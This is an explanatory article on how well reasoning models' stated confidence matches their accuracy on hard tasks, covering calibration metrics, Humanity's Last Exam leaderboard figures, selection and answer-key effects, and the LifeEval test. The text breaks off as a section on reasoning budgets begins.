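# Confidence and accuracy in reasoning models on the hardest tasks, and whether longer reasoning makes them less coherent

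## What it means for a model's confidence to match its accuracy

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out a long stretch of working, called its chain of thought or trace, before it answers a question. On request, it also gives a probability that its answer is right. Calibration is the agreement between these probabilities and the model's actual accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers to which it attaches a probability of 90% are right.

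On hard questions, the share a model gets right can be far lower than its stated confidence. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. The conjectures were in geometric analysis, a field that studies curved spaces with differential equations. The model gave a probability for each before the main attempt. An audit left 87 conjectures that were clearly stated and still open. The average stated probability was 61.7%, and the model settled nine of the 87, or 10.3%. Of the eight conjectures it rated between 80% and 89%, it settled three.

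These forecasts were about problems the model had picked for itself, so the numbers don't carry over directly to finished answers on everyday questions. But models are overconfident there too. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by models from six laboratories, found that the models routinely reported 90–100% confidence but were right far less often. GPT-5.6 Sol reported confidence in that range for almost all its answers, while Anthropic's Fable 5 reported more varied confidence levels.

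### Chains of thought, runs and reasoning budgets

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A reasoning model repeats this hundreds or thousands of times before it gives its answer. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, report that this reasoning differs from the shorter step-by-step answers of ordinary chat models because the model also tries alternative approaches, checks its answers and backtracks.

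Because the draws are random, the same question can lead to a different trace and a different answer on each run, or complete attempt. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models three times each at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature is the setting that controls how often the draw picks a token other than the most likely one. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 76.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points between runs. Individual answers can still flip between runs when overall accuracy is this stable. The part of a model's error that repeats across runs is its bias, the part that changes is its variance, and the share of the error that is variance is its error-incoherence.

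The reasoning budget is a setting that lets users influence how much a model reasons, and it differs from the length of the trace the model writes. OpenAI's developer guide, which covers models up to GPT-6.2, lists effort levels that run from "none" to "max", depending on the model. The level only guides the model, which uses fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones, from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes its own effort setting as "soft guidance", and Claude decides on each request whether to think and for how long. Older Claude models took a budget in tokens, which Anthropic's *extended thinking* documentation described as a maximum that the model might not use up.

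If a researcher fixes the reasoning budget and finds that the longest traces end in wrong answers most often, length may not be the cause. The model writes more on problems that are hard for it, and it gets more of those wrong, so the pattern would appear even if length did no harm. To measure the effect of extra reasoning, the researcher has to give the same model the same questions at both a low budget and a high one.

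### Where a confidence figure comes from

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model to state it. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, and their prompt explained that 25 means a random guess among four options. Yoon and colleagues instead offered ten bands, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". In both cases the model generates its answer the same way it generates other text, and nothing in that process forces the answer to match how often the model is right. ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that the stated confidence may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

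A model's stated confidence can also change while its answer stays the same. In one demonstration, Yoon and colleagues cut off a model's reasoning trace at successive points and made the model answer at each one. It correctly answered "Cleisthenes" every time, but its confidence fell when Pericles came up in the trace as an alternative and rose again after he was ruled out.

Confidence can also be measured from the probabilities the model computes for the answer tokens. If the options are A to D and the model gives the token "B" a probability of 0.7, then 0.7 can serve as its confidence, without asking the model to state one. This works best with lettered options, because in free text the probability of an answer is split among its many wordings. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington,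 the first US president". In reasoning models, once the trace has concluded "so the answer is B", the next "B" is close to certain even if the argument was weak, so its probability mostly measures whether the model will repeat its own conclusion.

Agreement across runs measures confidence without access to the model's internals. If a user asks the same question ten times and seven runs give the same answer, the confidence in that answer is 0.7. This takes ten runs instead of one, and it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time, because ten identical wrong answers get the same confidence of 1.0 as ten identical right ones.

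A user in a chat window can ask a model for its stated confidence and can estimate agreement by repeating the question in fresh conversations. Users can't see token probabilities, and often developers can't either. In 2025, Microsoft's documentation for the OpenAI reasoning models it hosts listed both token probabilities and temperature as unsupported. Without the temperature setting, developers there could not turn down the randomness. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a participant quotes an error message that rules out token probabilities for reasoning models, although the same participant still got some from GPT-5.1. OpenAI also releases only a summary of the reasoning trace, not the raw trace. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies stated confidence for this reason, as does most research on closed models.

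### Calibration error, the overconfidence gap, the Brier score and discrimination

Suppose a model gives $N$ answers. Let $c_i$ be the confidence, from 0 to 1, that it states for answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $c$ it uses, the share of right answers among those given with that confidence is $c$.

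The overconfidence gap is the crudest summary, the mean stated confidence minus the accuracy:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i$$

The gap is a model's average stated confidence minus its accuracy, in percentage points. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) measured it for 11 models, five of them reasoning models and none newer than 2025. Across six sets of questions, the average stated confidence was 88% and the accuracy was 79%, a gap of 9 points. The sign of the gap distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence, but the two can cancel out. A model that gives half its answers at 90% confidence and half at 50%, and is right 70% of the time in both halves, has a gap of zero even though its confidence is 20 points too high in one half and 20 points too low in the other.

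Calibration error prevents the cancelling. The researcher sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. In bin $b$ there are $n_b$ answers, with mean confidence $\bar c_b$ and accuracy $a_b$. The weighted-mean version, which most papers call the expected calibration error or ECE, is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar c_b - a_b\right|$$

and the root-mean-square version is

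$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\bar c_b - a_b)^2}$$

The root-mean-square calibration error is never smaller than the ECE on the same bins, and it grows faster when a few bins are badly miscalibrated. If 90 answers out of 100 are perfectly calibrated and the other ten are off by 80 points, the ECE is 0.08 and the root-mean-square error is 0.25. Kadavath and colleagues considered the root-mean-square version better motivated in theory but less common in practice. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions, reports the root-mean-square version, so its figures are not directly comparable with another paper's ECE.

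The same set of answers can yield somewhat different calibration errors depending on how they are binned, so small differences between papers mean little. ffrench-Constant and colleagues used ten bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues used ten with equal numbers of predictions in each, and Khaitan and colleagues used five, all above 50%. Michael and colleagues added an eleventh bin for answers at exactly 100%.

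The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The score's main advantage is that a model can't improve its expected score by misreporting its confidence. If the true chance of being right is $q$ and the model states $p$, the expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which rearranges to $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The second term is fixed once the model has chosen its answer, and the first is zero only when $p = q$. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Blind guessing among four options at a stated 25% scores 0.1875 on average.

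None of these measures isolates what a user often wants most, which is to know which answers to trust. That is discrimination, and the usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple reading. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random; the AUROC is the probability that the right one carries the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

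$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model could halve every number it states and keep the same score.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 30 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 10 are right. Its accuracy is 40%. Its mean confidence is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%, so the overconfidence gap is 38 points.

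To compute the calibration errors, we treat each confidence level as a bin. At 90% confidence the model is right half the time, so the distance is 0.40. At 60% it is right a quarter of the time, so the distance is 0.35. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.38. The root-mean-square error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.1225, which is also about 0.38 because the two distances are nearly equal. The ECE equals the gap because the model is overconfident at both levels, so the errors don't cancel.

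The AUROC comes from comparing each of the 40 right answers with each of the 60 wrong ones, which gives 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 900 pairs, the two tie in 1,200, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 300. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (900 + 600) / 2,400 = 0.625. The confidence levels are much too high, but they carry some information, because an answer at 90% is twice as likely to be right as an answer at 60%.

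A second model might also answer 40 of the 100 questions correctly but report 40% confidence in every answer. Its calibration error would be zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5, so its confidence scores wouldn't help a user identify the 40 correct answers.

| | 90% or 60% | Always 40% | First model, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Mean confidence | 78% | 40% | 40% |
| Overconfidence gap | 38 points | 0 | 0 |
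| ECE | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| RMS calibration error | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.225 |
| AUROC | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.625 |

The last column shows the first model with each "90%" changed to 50% and each "60%" changed to 25%. This removes the calibration error and leaves the ranking unchanged. Poor calibration is in this sense easier to fix than poor ranking, provided that there is an answer key from which to learn the right labels and that future questions resemble those in the key. Relabelling can't improve the ranking of the model that always reports 40%, because it gives every answer the same label.

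The Brier scores in the table combine both qualities. When all the answers in a bin share one confidence, the score splits exactly into three terms:

$$\text{Brier} = (\text{RMS error})^2 - \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(a_b - a)^2 + a(1-a)$$

Here $a$ is the overall accuracy. The first term measures miscalibration. The second lowers the score when the model's confidence separates answers into groups that differ in accuracy, and the third depends only on overall accuracy. For the first model the sum is 0.145 − 0.015 + 0.24 = 0.37. The constant model's first two terms are zero, so it scores better, at 0.24. Choosing by Brier score alone would therefore favor the constant model, even though its confidence is the same for correct and incorrect answers.

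Real results show the same pattern. In the study of open conjectures, the ECE was 0.513, which equals the overconfidence gap apart from rounding because the model was overconfident in every band. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every conjecture a 50% chance, or the roughly 0.09 by giving each 10%. Yet the AUROC, which measures ranking, was 0.714. Khaitan and colleagues point out that the model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more, against 5 of the other 70. The AUROC is a rough figure because there were only nine successes, some of them from closely related problems. It still suggests that a mathematician could have used the model's probabilities to decide where to start, but should not have treated them as the actual chances of success.

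Models also rank differently on accuracy than on calibration. In *ConfidenceBench*, the most accurate model was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at 82.7% with an ECE of 0.086. Claude Opus 4.6 was almost seven percentage points less accurate but had a lower ECE, 0.069. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 70.5% right and had a lower ECE than any model, 0.053. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right 55.3% of the time with an ECE of 0.344, and its Brier score of 0.367 was nearly twice that of guessing at random and stating 25% confidence.

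AUROC can also be misleading. Yoon and colleagues found a few cases in which a non-reasoning model beat its reasoning counterpart on AUROC alone, and they traced this to the multiple-choice format. The non-reasoning models gave 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options. When it wasn't, they picked the closest option and gave 85%. Both values are high, but the difference between them was enough for a good ranking score. That difference depended on the list of options, which a user asking an open question doesn't have.

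### The belief that models "mostly know what they know"

Research on whether language models have a usable sense of their own reliability began with a negative result on much earlier systems. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested whether the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2, three leading models at the time, matched their accuracy on question answering, and found that the answer was "a relatively emphatic no".

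Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic got more hopeful results with models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated across a wide range of multiple-choice tests when the researchers lettered the options and read the models' confidence from the token probabilities. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. But replacing one option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration, because the models were biased against choosing it.

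The team then tried two kinds of self-assessment. In the first, the model produced an answer and then judged whether it was true or false. The probability it gave to "true" is called P(True). P(True) was reasonably calibrated when the prompt included solved examples, but without them it was poorly calibrated and hovered around 50%. The second, P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will get a question right, estimated before any particular answer is proposed. It resembles the forecasts that Khaitan and colleagues collected four years later. The researchers drew 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model to predict the share that were right. Its predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.864. On a different task, supplying the last word of a story passage, the AUROC fell to 0.606 and calibration was very poor.

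Kadavath and colleagues worked almost entirely with plain language models, which had learned only to predict text. In a brief side experiment, they examined a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turns a text predictor into an assistant by rewarding the responses people prefer. The model's token probabilities matched its accuracy poorly. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which flattens all the probabilities by the same rule, largely corrected the mismatch on three tests, so the original probabilities still contained most of the information needed. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that no such adjustment could undo.

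OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 described the same kind of damage in a much stronger model, whose token probabilities were less well calibrated after this post-training than before it. Mei and colleagues, who cite the result, attribute it to the training objective, which is not a proper scoring rule and so does not favour honest probabilities.

Both findings are now dated, and they concern token probabilities in models that did not write long traces before answering. They don't settle whether a reasoning model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Reasoning models learn multi-step working through reinforcement learning, a kind of training already suspected in 2022 of harming calibration, and the confidence users see is a number the model writes out. When Mei and colleagues tested four such models from the winter of 2024–25, the stated confidence was often above 85% on wrong answers.

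## How calibration changes as questions get harder

Most of the published figures on models' confidence in their answers to hard questions come from a single test, Humanity's Last Exam. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released it in January 2025, when leading models already scored above 90% on popular tests. It has 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects, and 41% of the questions are mathematical. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports, and another is which syllables in a verse of Biblical Hebrew are closed. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest have short, exact answers.

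The unusual way the organizers chose the questions affects how to read the results. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026) describes how nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, competed for a $500,000 prize pool. Several leading models attempted each question first, and it went to human reviewers only if the models failed it or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped refine these, and the organizers and expert reviewers approved the final set. After the release, the organizers ran a bounty program for errors and removed questions that a web search could easily answer.

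For Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, each model must supply an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. OpenAI's o3-mini extracts the answer and compares it with the answer key. Scale then uses the stated confidences to compute a root-mean-square calibration error from 0 to 100, but the leaderboard ranks models by accuracy alone.

### Rising accuracy and falling error

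When Humanity's Last Exam launched, models got less than 10% of the questions right and had calibration errors above 80. In autumn 2026, the leading entry on the leaderboard has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. The runner-up has 46.5% and 20, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is third with 46.4% and 51. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces part of the May 2026 leaderboard, where OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro has 44.3% and 38 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 has 36.2% and 47. The accuracy figures have margins of about two points either way, so the runner-up and Gemini are level on accuracy even though their calibration errors are 31 points apart.

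Much of the fall in calibration error from above 80 to 39 could come from higher accuracy alone, even if models got no better at recognizing which of their answers are wrong. A model that gave 95% confidence to every answer would have a calibration error of 95 minus its accuracy. Its error would be 87 with 8% of answers right, about 49 with 46.4% right, and about 40 with 54.8% right.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's error of 51 is slightly worse than that of an imaginary model that has the same accuracy and always says 95%. The leading entry's error of 39 is only about one point better than such a model would get at that entry's accuracy. Such a model is plausible, since GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% or more in the audit of six laboratories described earlier. The runner-up's error is 28 or 29 points below that of a model that always says 95%, so its stated confidence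 must be much lower, at least on many of the questions.

A model can become less confident without getting better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model with Gemini's accuracy gave 50% confidence to every answer, its calibration error would be about 4, apart from sampling noise, which is far better than any entry on the leaderboard. AUROC would reveal that its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, but the leaderboard doesn't report that measure.

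### A comparison with random confidence

OpenAI's o3 had a much lower calibration error than earlier models. In April 2025, Scale's researchers checked this result in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025). They kept each model's answers, replaced every stated confidence with a random number between 0 and 100, and recomputed the calibration error. If a model's stated confidence is informative, its calibration error should be much lower with the original confidences than with the random ones.

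o3's calibration error was 34 with its own confidences and 36 with random ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Using random confidences reduced the error of its predecessor, o1, from 83 to 45. o3's confidences were spread almost evenly from 0 to 100, and the researchers saw no strong relation between them and its accuracy. But o3 gave very high confidences, such as 95%, much less often than o1, and on questions this hard that is enough to cut the error by more than half.

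The random baseline depends only on accuracy. If confidence is uniform between 0 and 1 and unrelated to whether the answer is right, and the accuracy is $a$, the root-mean-square error is

$$\sqrt{\int_0^1 (c-a)^2\,dc} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12} + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}-a\right)^2}$$

The baseline error is smallest, at 0.29, when accuracy is 50%. The baseline gets harder to beat as models approach that accuracy, so an error that looked respectable in early 2025 no longer does. For a selection of entries, the table shows the baseline error given by the formula and the error of the imaginary model that always reports 95% confidence.

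| Model | Accuracy | Reported error | If always 95% | If random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92 | 55 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 87 | 51 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 34 | 75 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 73 | 40 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 70 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 59 | 32 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 51 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 49 | 29 |
| Runner-up | 46.5% | 20 | 49 | 29 |
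| Leading entry | 54.8% | 39 | 40 | 29 |

Only o3 and the runner-up do better than random confidence. The leading entry has the highest accuracy but does worse than random confidence. There is also no steady trend over time. The o3 model, from early 2025, improves on a baseline that always gives 95% confidence by more than any later entry in the table.

The formula gives values four to six points higher than the baselines that Han and colleagues computed. They also report an error of 83 for o1, although its average confidence of 93% makes its overconfidence gap 85 points. A root-mean-square error can't be smaller than that gap if both cover the same answers. Scale's code seems to give slightly lower figures than the textbook definition, so differences of a few points between models shouldn't carry much weight. Even if we subtract six points from the random baseline, the runner-up still narrowly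 beats it.

Phan and colleagues separately list models released after the exam, because their developers had access to the public questions. If a model has seen some of the answers in training, its accuracy rises and its calibration error falls, but neither improvement necessarily carries over to new questions. The organizers hold back a private set of questions to detect this, but Scale Labs doesn't publish results on that set.

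### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

To test whether o3 was just a more cautious model, Han and colleagues gave the same models GSM8K, a set of simple arithmetic word problems. o3 got 96.7% of them right, but its average stated confidence was only 84%, and its calibration error was 24. o1's stated confidence was almost always 100%, and its calibration error was 4. The caution that had improved o3's calibration on the hard exam made it underconfident on these easy problems.

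A small change to the prompt also changed o3's confidence. When the researchers asked the models to explain their confidence as well as their answer, o3's average confidence on the arithmetic problems rose to 90% and its calibration error fell to 9, even though it didn't give the explanations. Because the prompt changed o3's measured calibration while barely changing its accuracy, there is reason to be careful with any figure based on one prompt.

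Still, o3, o4-mini and o1 were all less confident on the exam than on the arithmetic, but their confidence fell far less than their accuracy. o3's confidence fell by 29 points and its accuracy by 76. For o4-mini, a smaller model, the drops were 22 and 79, and for o1 they were 7 and 88.

Psychologists have documented the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. One explanation is regression to the mean. Suppose confidence is a noisy signal of the chance of being right. Then when a test gets harder, accuracy falls by the full amount but confidence falls by less. A simple version of this idea, with $q$ for the true chance of being right, $m$ for its average over all the questions and $k$ for how strongly confidence responds, is

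$$c = m + k(q-m), \qquad c-q = (1-k)(m-q)$$

If $k$ is 1, confidence tracks difficulty perfectly. If $k$ is below 1, the gap is positive on questions harder than average and negative on easier ones. This explanation doesn't depend on vanity or wishful thinking, so it can apply to software as well as people.

Michael and colleagues, who registered their analysis plan in advance, found this pattern in the 11 models they tested. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where average accuracy was 58.6%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were much easier for the models, all but the smallest were consistently underconfident. But logic puzzles differ from trivia questions in many ways besides difficulty, so the researchers built a test that let them vary the difficulty without changing the task.

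### LifeEval

The test, LifeEval, uses questions about life expectancy. Given a person's sex and current age, a model predicts the age at which they will die and gives the probability that this prediction is within a set margin of the truth. The margin is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, and a narrower margin makes the question harder. The probability can be fairly high for an 80-year-old man with a 20-year margin, but it should be low for a newborn with a one-year margin, because any guess will probably miss.

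There is no individual person behind the question. The researchers score the prediction against life tables from the US Social Security Administration. For a predicted age $\hat y$, a margin $r$, a current age $a$ and a sex $s$, the true probability of success is

$$p = \sum_{i=\hat y-r}^{\hat y+r} S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s)$$

Here $S_i$ is the chance that someone of age $a$ survives to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance that a person who has reached age $i$ dies at that age. The sum is the chance of dying at an age inside the margin. The researchers can therefore compare the stated confidence on each question with a known probability, instead of grouping answers and counting how many were right.

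On the hardest questions, those with a margin of one year, the 11 models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability of success was 9.6%. On the easiest, with a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence therefore rose a little over half as much as the true probability (46 points versus 82). If the relationship between these two results is a straight line, the models change from overconfident to underconfident at a true probability of about 66%.

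The averages across all eleven models hide a large difference between the reasoning models and the rest. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. On the whole test, the reasoning models had a mean confidence of 53.5% and a score of 54.2%, while the others were overconfident by about 14 points.

Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls in step with accuracy as questions get harder, and a slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't respond at all. The reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the other models 0.73. Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model from 2024, had a slope of 0.996. Its confidence averaged about 80% and apparently stayed near that level whether the margin was one year or twenty. The reasoning models also differed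 among themselves, with slopes of 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.33 for Claude Sonnet 4.

These are the most encouraging results for reasoning models on this subject, but they have limits. The reasoning models were newer or larger than most of the others, and the researchers prompted all 11 models to work step by step, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning training. Some models may have seen the life tables in training. More importantly, a model can tell from a LifeEval question how hard it is, because it can estimate the answer's uncertainty from roughly the same facts it uses to find the answer. On a question about a hummingbird's tendons or a long proof, the model may have no such facts, and the error may be in a step that seems sound.

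A model can also show the hard-easy effect while being perfectly calibrated overall. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering correctly on half the questions in a set and a 90% chance on the other half, but can't tell which are which. If it gives 50% confidence on every question, it is perfectly calibrated overall, but 40 points overconfident on the hard half and 40 points underconfident on the easy half. Someone who asks it only hard questions will see only the overconfidence. LifeEval rules out this explanation for models such as Haiku 3, because each question states the margin, which the models could have used to judge its difficulty.

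### Does the exam manufacture overconfidence?

A similar problem affects Humanity's Last Exam, and it is more serious there because the organizers chose questions that models had failed. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 80% confidence and 800 are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. Someone then makes an exam from the 200 questions it got wrong. On this exam the model's confidence is still 80% but its accuracy is zero, which is an overconfidence gap of 80 points even though the model hasn't changed.

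Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design". They don't say this about the calibration errors, but those are also partly by design, because calibration error depends on accuracy.

If the model takes the exam again, the size of the gap depends on whether its mistakes repeat. If it gets the same 200 questions wrong on every run, the 80-point gap remains. If it has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly on each run, it will get about 160 of the 200 right and the gap will disappear. Models at launch got less than 10% right, so most of their mistakes evidently did repeat, and the selection problem applies to them almost in full.

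It can't explain everything, though, and some algebra shows roughly where it stops. Take a perfectly calibrated model whose accuracy on the full pool of questions is $m$. Its average confidence on the answers it gets wrong is

$$E[c \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{E[c(1-c)]}{E[1-c]} = m - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)}{1-m}$$

A calibrated model's average confidence on its wrong answers can't exceed its accuracy on all the questions. If its confidence varies, the average is lower, because the answers it is less confident in are wrong more often. For example, a model might give half its answers at 95% confidence and half at 65%, and be right at those rates. Its overall accuracy is 80%, but its average confidence on the wrong answers is about 69%, because most of them come from the 65% group.

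About 13,000 of the 70,000 attempts to write a question for the exam produced one that the models failed. A model used in the filtering therefore failed on roughly 19% or more of all the attempts, so its accuracy on the whole pool was at most about 81%. If it was calibrated, its confidence on the surviving questions should average no more than 81%. o1's confidence on the exam averaged 93%. If o1 took part in the filtering, selection could account for most of the 85-point gap between its confidence and its accuracy, but at least 12 points would remain unexplained.

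That bound is rough because it ignores the looser rule for multiple-choice questions and contributors' ability to try several versions of the same question. It also assumes that the human reviewers didn't happen to prefer questions on which the model had been especially confident. But it shows that the launch figures are much weaker evidence of general overconfidence than they look, since a model with a calibration error of 83 on this exam could have a far smaller error on the questions people ordinarily ask.

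The selection effect should be weaker for later models, because the organizers didn't filter the questions against those models' answers. It doesn't vanish, since newer models tend to struggle with some of the same things, but its exact size is hard to work out without knowing how much old and new models' mistakes overlap. Selection is an especially poor explanation for the difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the runner-up, because they faced the same questions and got the same share right, yet one had a calibration error of 51 and the other 20.

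### Wrong answers in the answer key

Some answers in the answer key are wrong, which is another reason to distrust the exam's figures. If a model gives the right answer with 95% confidence and the key is wrong, the model is scored as both wrong and overconfident.

The filtering made this more likely. Suppose 3% of the attempted questions, or 2,100 out of 70,000, had a wrong answer in the key. Models that answered them correctly would be marked wrong, so nearly all of these questions would pass the filter. They would then make up about 16% of the 13,000 questions that remained, five times their original share, and human reviewers would have to catch them.

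The reviewers of *Humanity's Last Exam* evidently missed many errors. The research organization FutureHouse judged that about 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers might be incorrect, according to a version of Wikipedia's article on the exam that includes results for February 2026. The exam's team partly replicated that finding. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) went through all 2,500 questions, verified 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143, and classed the other 689 as uncertain. Models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected set, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items that had been faulty.

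If accuracy rises by 7 to 10 points and stated confidence stays the same, the overconfidence gap shrinks by 7 to 10 points. That is a small share of the gap for a model like o1 but a much larger share for a recent model. The runner-up's error is only 20, so faulty questions could account for a third or even half of it. As models improve, errors in the answer key make up a growing share of what looks like overconfidence.

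The Center for AI Safety has been revising the exam for this reason. Scale Labs announced the September 2026 version of HLE-Rolling, a separate edition that the Center updates with corrections from its own checks and from outside experts. The update also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the held-back set. Correcting the answer key removes false evidence of overconfidence, but replacing easy questions with hard ones lowers accuracy and widens the gap between confidence and accuracy if confidence doesn't fall to match. If "easy" means that current models get a question right, the replacement also reintroduces the selection problem for those models. A change in calibration error between the old exam and HLE-Rolling would be hard to interpret unless the same models were tested on both.

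LifeEval avoids these problems because its questions come from a formula. The researchers varied sex, age and margin, and didn't drop any question because a model had done badly on it. They removed some questions that at least one model had failed to answer in a usable format, which reduced the set from 808 to 751, but formatting has little to do with whether a prediction was good. The answers come from life tables, so they should be right unless the tables are badly mistaken. LifeEval still shows overconfidence on its hardest questions, so the effect is real, at least for the models tested. However, the average gap there is 25 points, far smaller than the gaps of 80 points or more on the exam.

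### Newer models and predictions of success

Evidence on the calibration of the strongest models of late 2026 is thin, partly because the newer tests tend to report only accuracy. The main leaderboard lists an accuracy of 46.1% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 but no calibration error. Calibration error is also missing for HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions that the exam's organizers released in September 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, half of its questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, and the company scores a single attempt at each by whether the answer is right. In October, Scale Labs listed accuracies of 60.6%, 55.0% and 53.2% for its top three entries, the third being Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but no calibration errors.

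Claude Fable 5.2 scored 80.2% on HLE-Diamond. At that accuracy, a model that always gave 95% confidence would have a calibration error of about 15 points, lower than any on the original leaderboard. Calibration error alone will soon be little use on this exam, and a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, such as AUROC, would be more informative.

Unsolved problems don't have this ceiling. Khaitan and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on 87 open conjectures, and it settled nine. Based on the probabilities it gave beforehand, it should have settled about 54.

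The questions in that study were also selected, because the model chose conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Selecting questions by confidence, unlike selecting them by failure, can't create a gap between confidence and accuracy in a calibrated model. Its answers at 80% confidence are still right 80% of the time after everything below 50% is discarded. If a model's estimates are noisy, this selection can expose a gap, because the highest estimates will include many that are too high. There was some selection by failure as well, since mathematicians had failed to settle these conjectures, but the model had this information and could have lowered its estimates accordingly.

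Predicting before the work starts is harder than judging a finished answer, because the model has to foresee obstacles. The same difficulty arises when a model works as an agent on a long task, such as building software through many actions. Small errors in its estimates can then add up quickly.

Suppose a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, and an agent believes that each has a 99% chance. If the steps are independent, it should predict a $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%, chance of completing the task. If the true chance per step is 97%, its chance of completing the task is $0.97^{50}$, or about 22%. An error of two points per step becomes an error of 39 points on the whole task. Real agents can notice a failed step and try again, so their chances may be better, and mistakes that affect several steps at once break the assumption of independence. But the example shows why an agent can be nearly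 calibrated on short questions and still badly overestimate its chances on a long task. A developer who wants to rely on such predictions would have to test them on whole tasks of similar length.

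## Whether more reasoning raises confidence faster than accuracy

A user who doubts an answer can raise the reasoning budget and ask again. The model may then be more accurate and also more confident, and whether the user is better informed depends on which of the two rose more. Let $\text{conf}(B)$ be the average stated confidence at a reasoning budget $B$, and $\text{acc}(B)$ the accuracy. When the budget goes from $B_1$ to $B_2$, the overconfidence gap changes by

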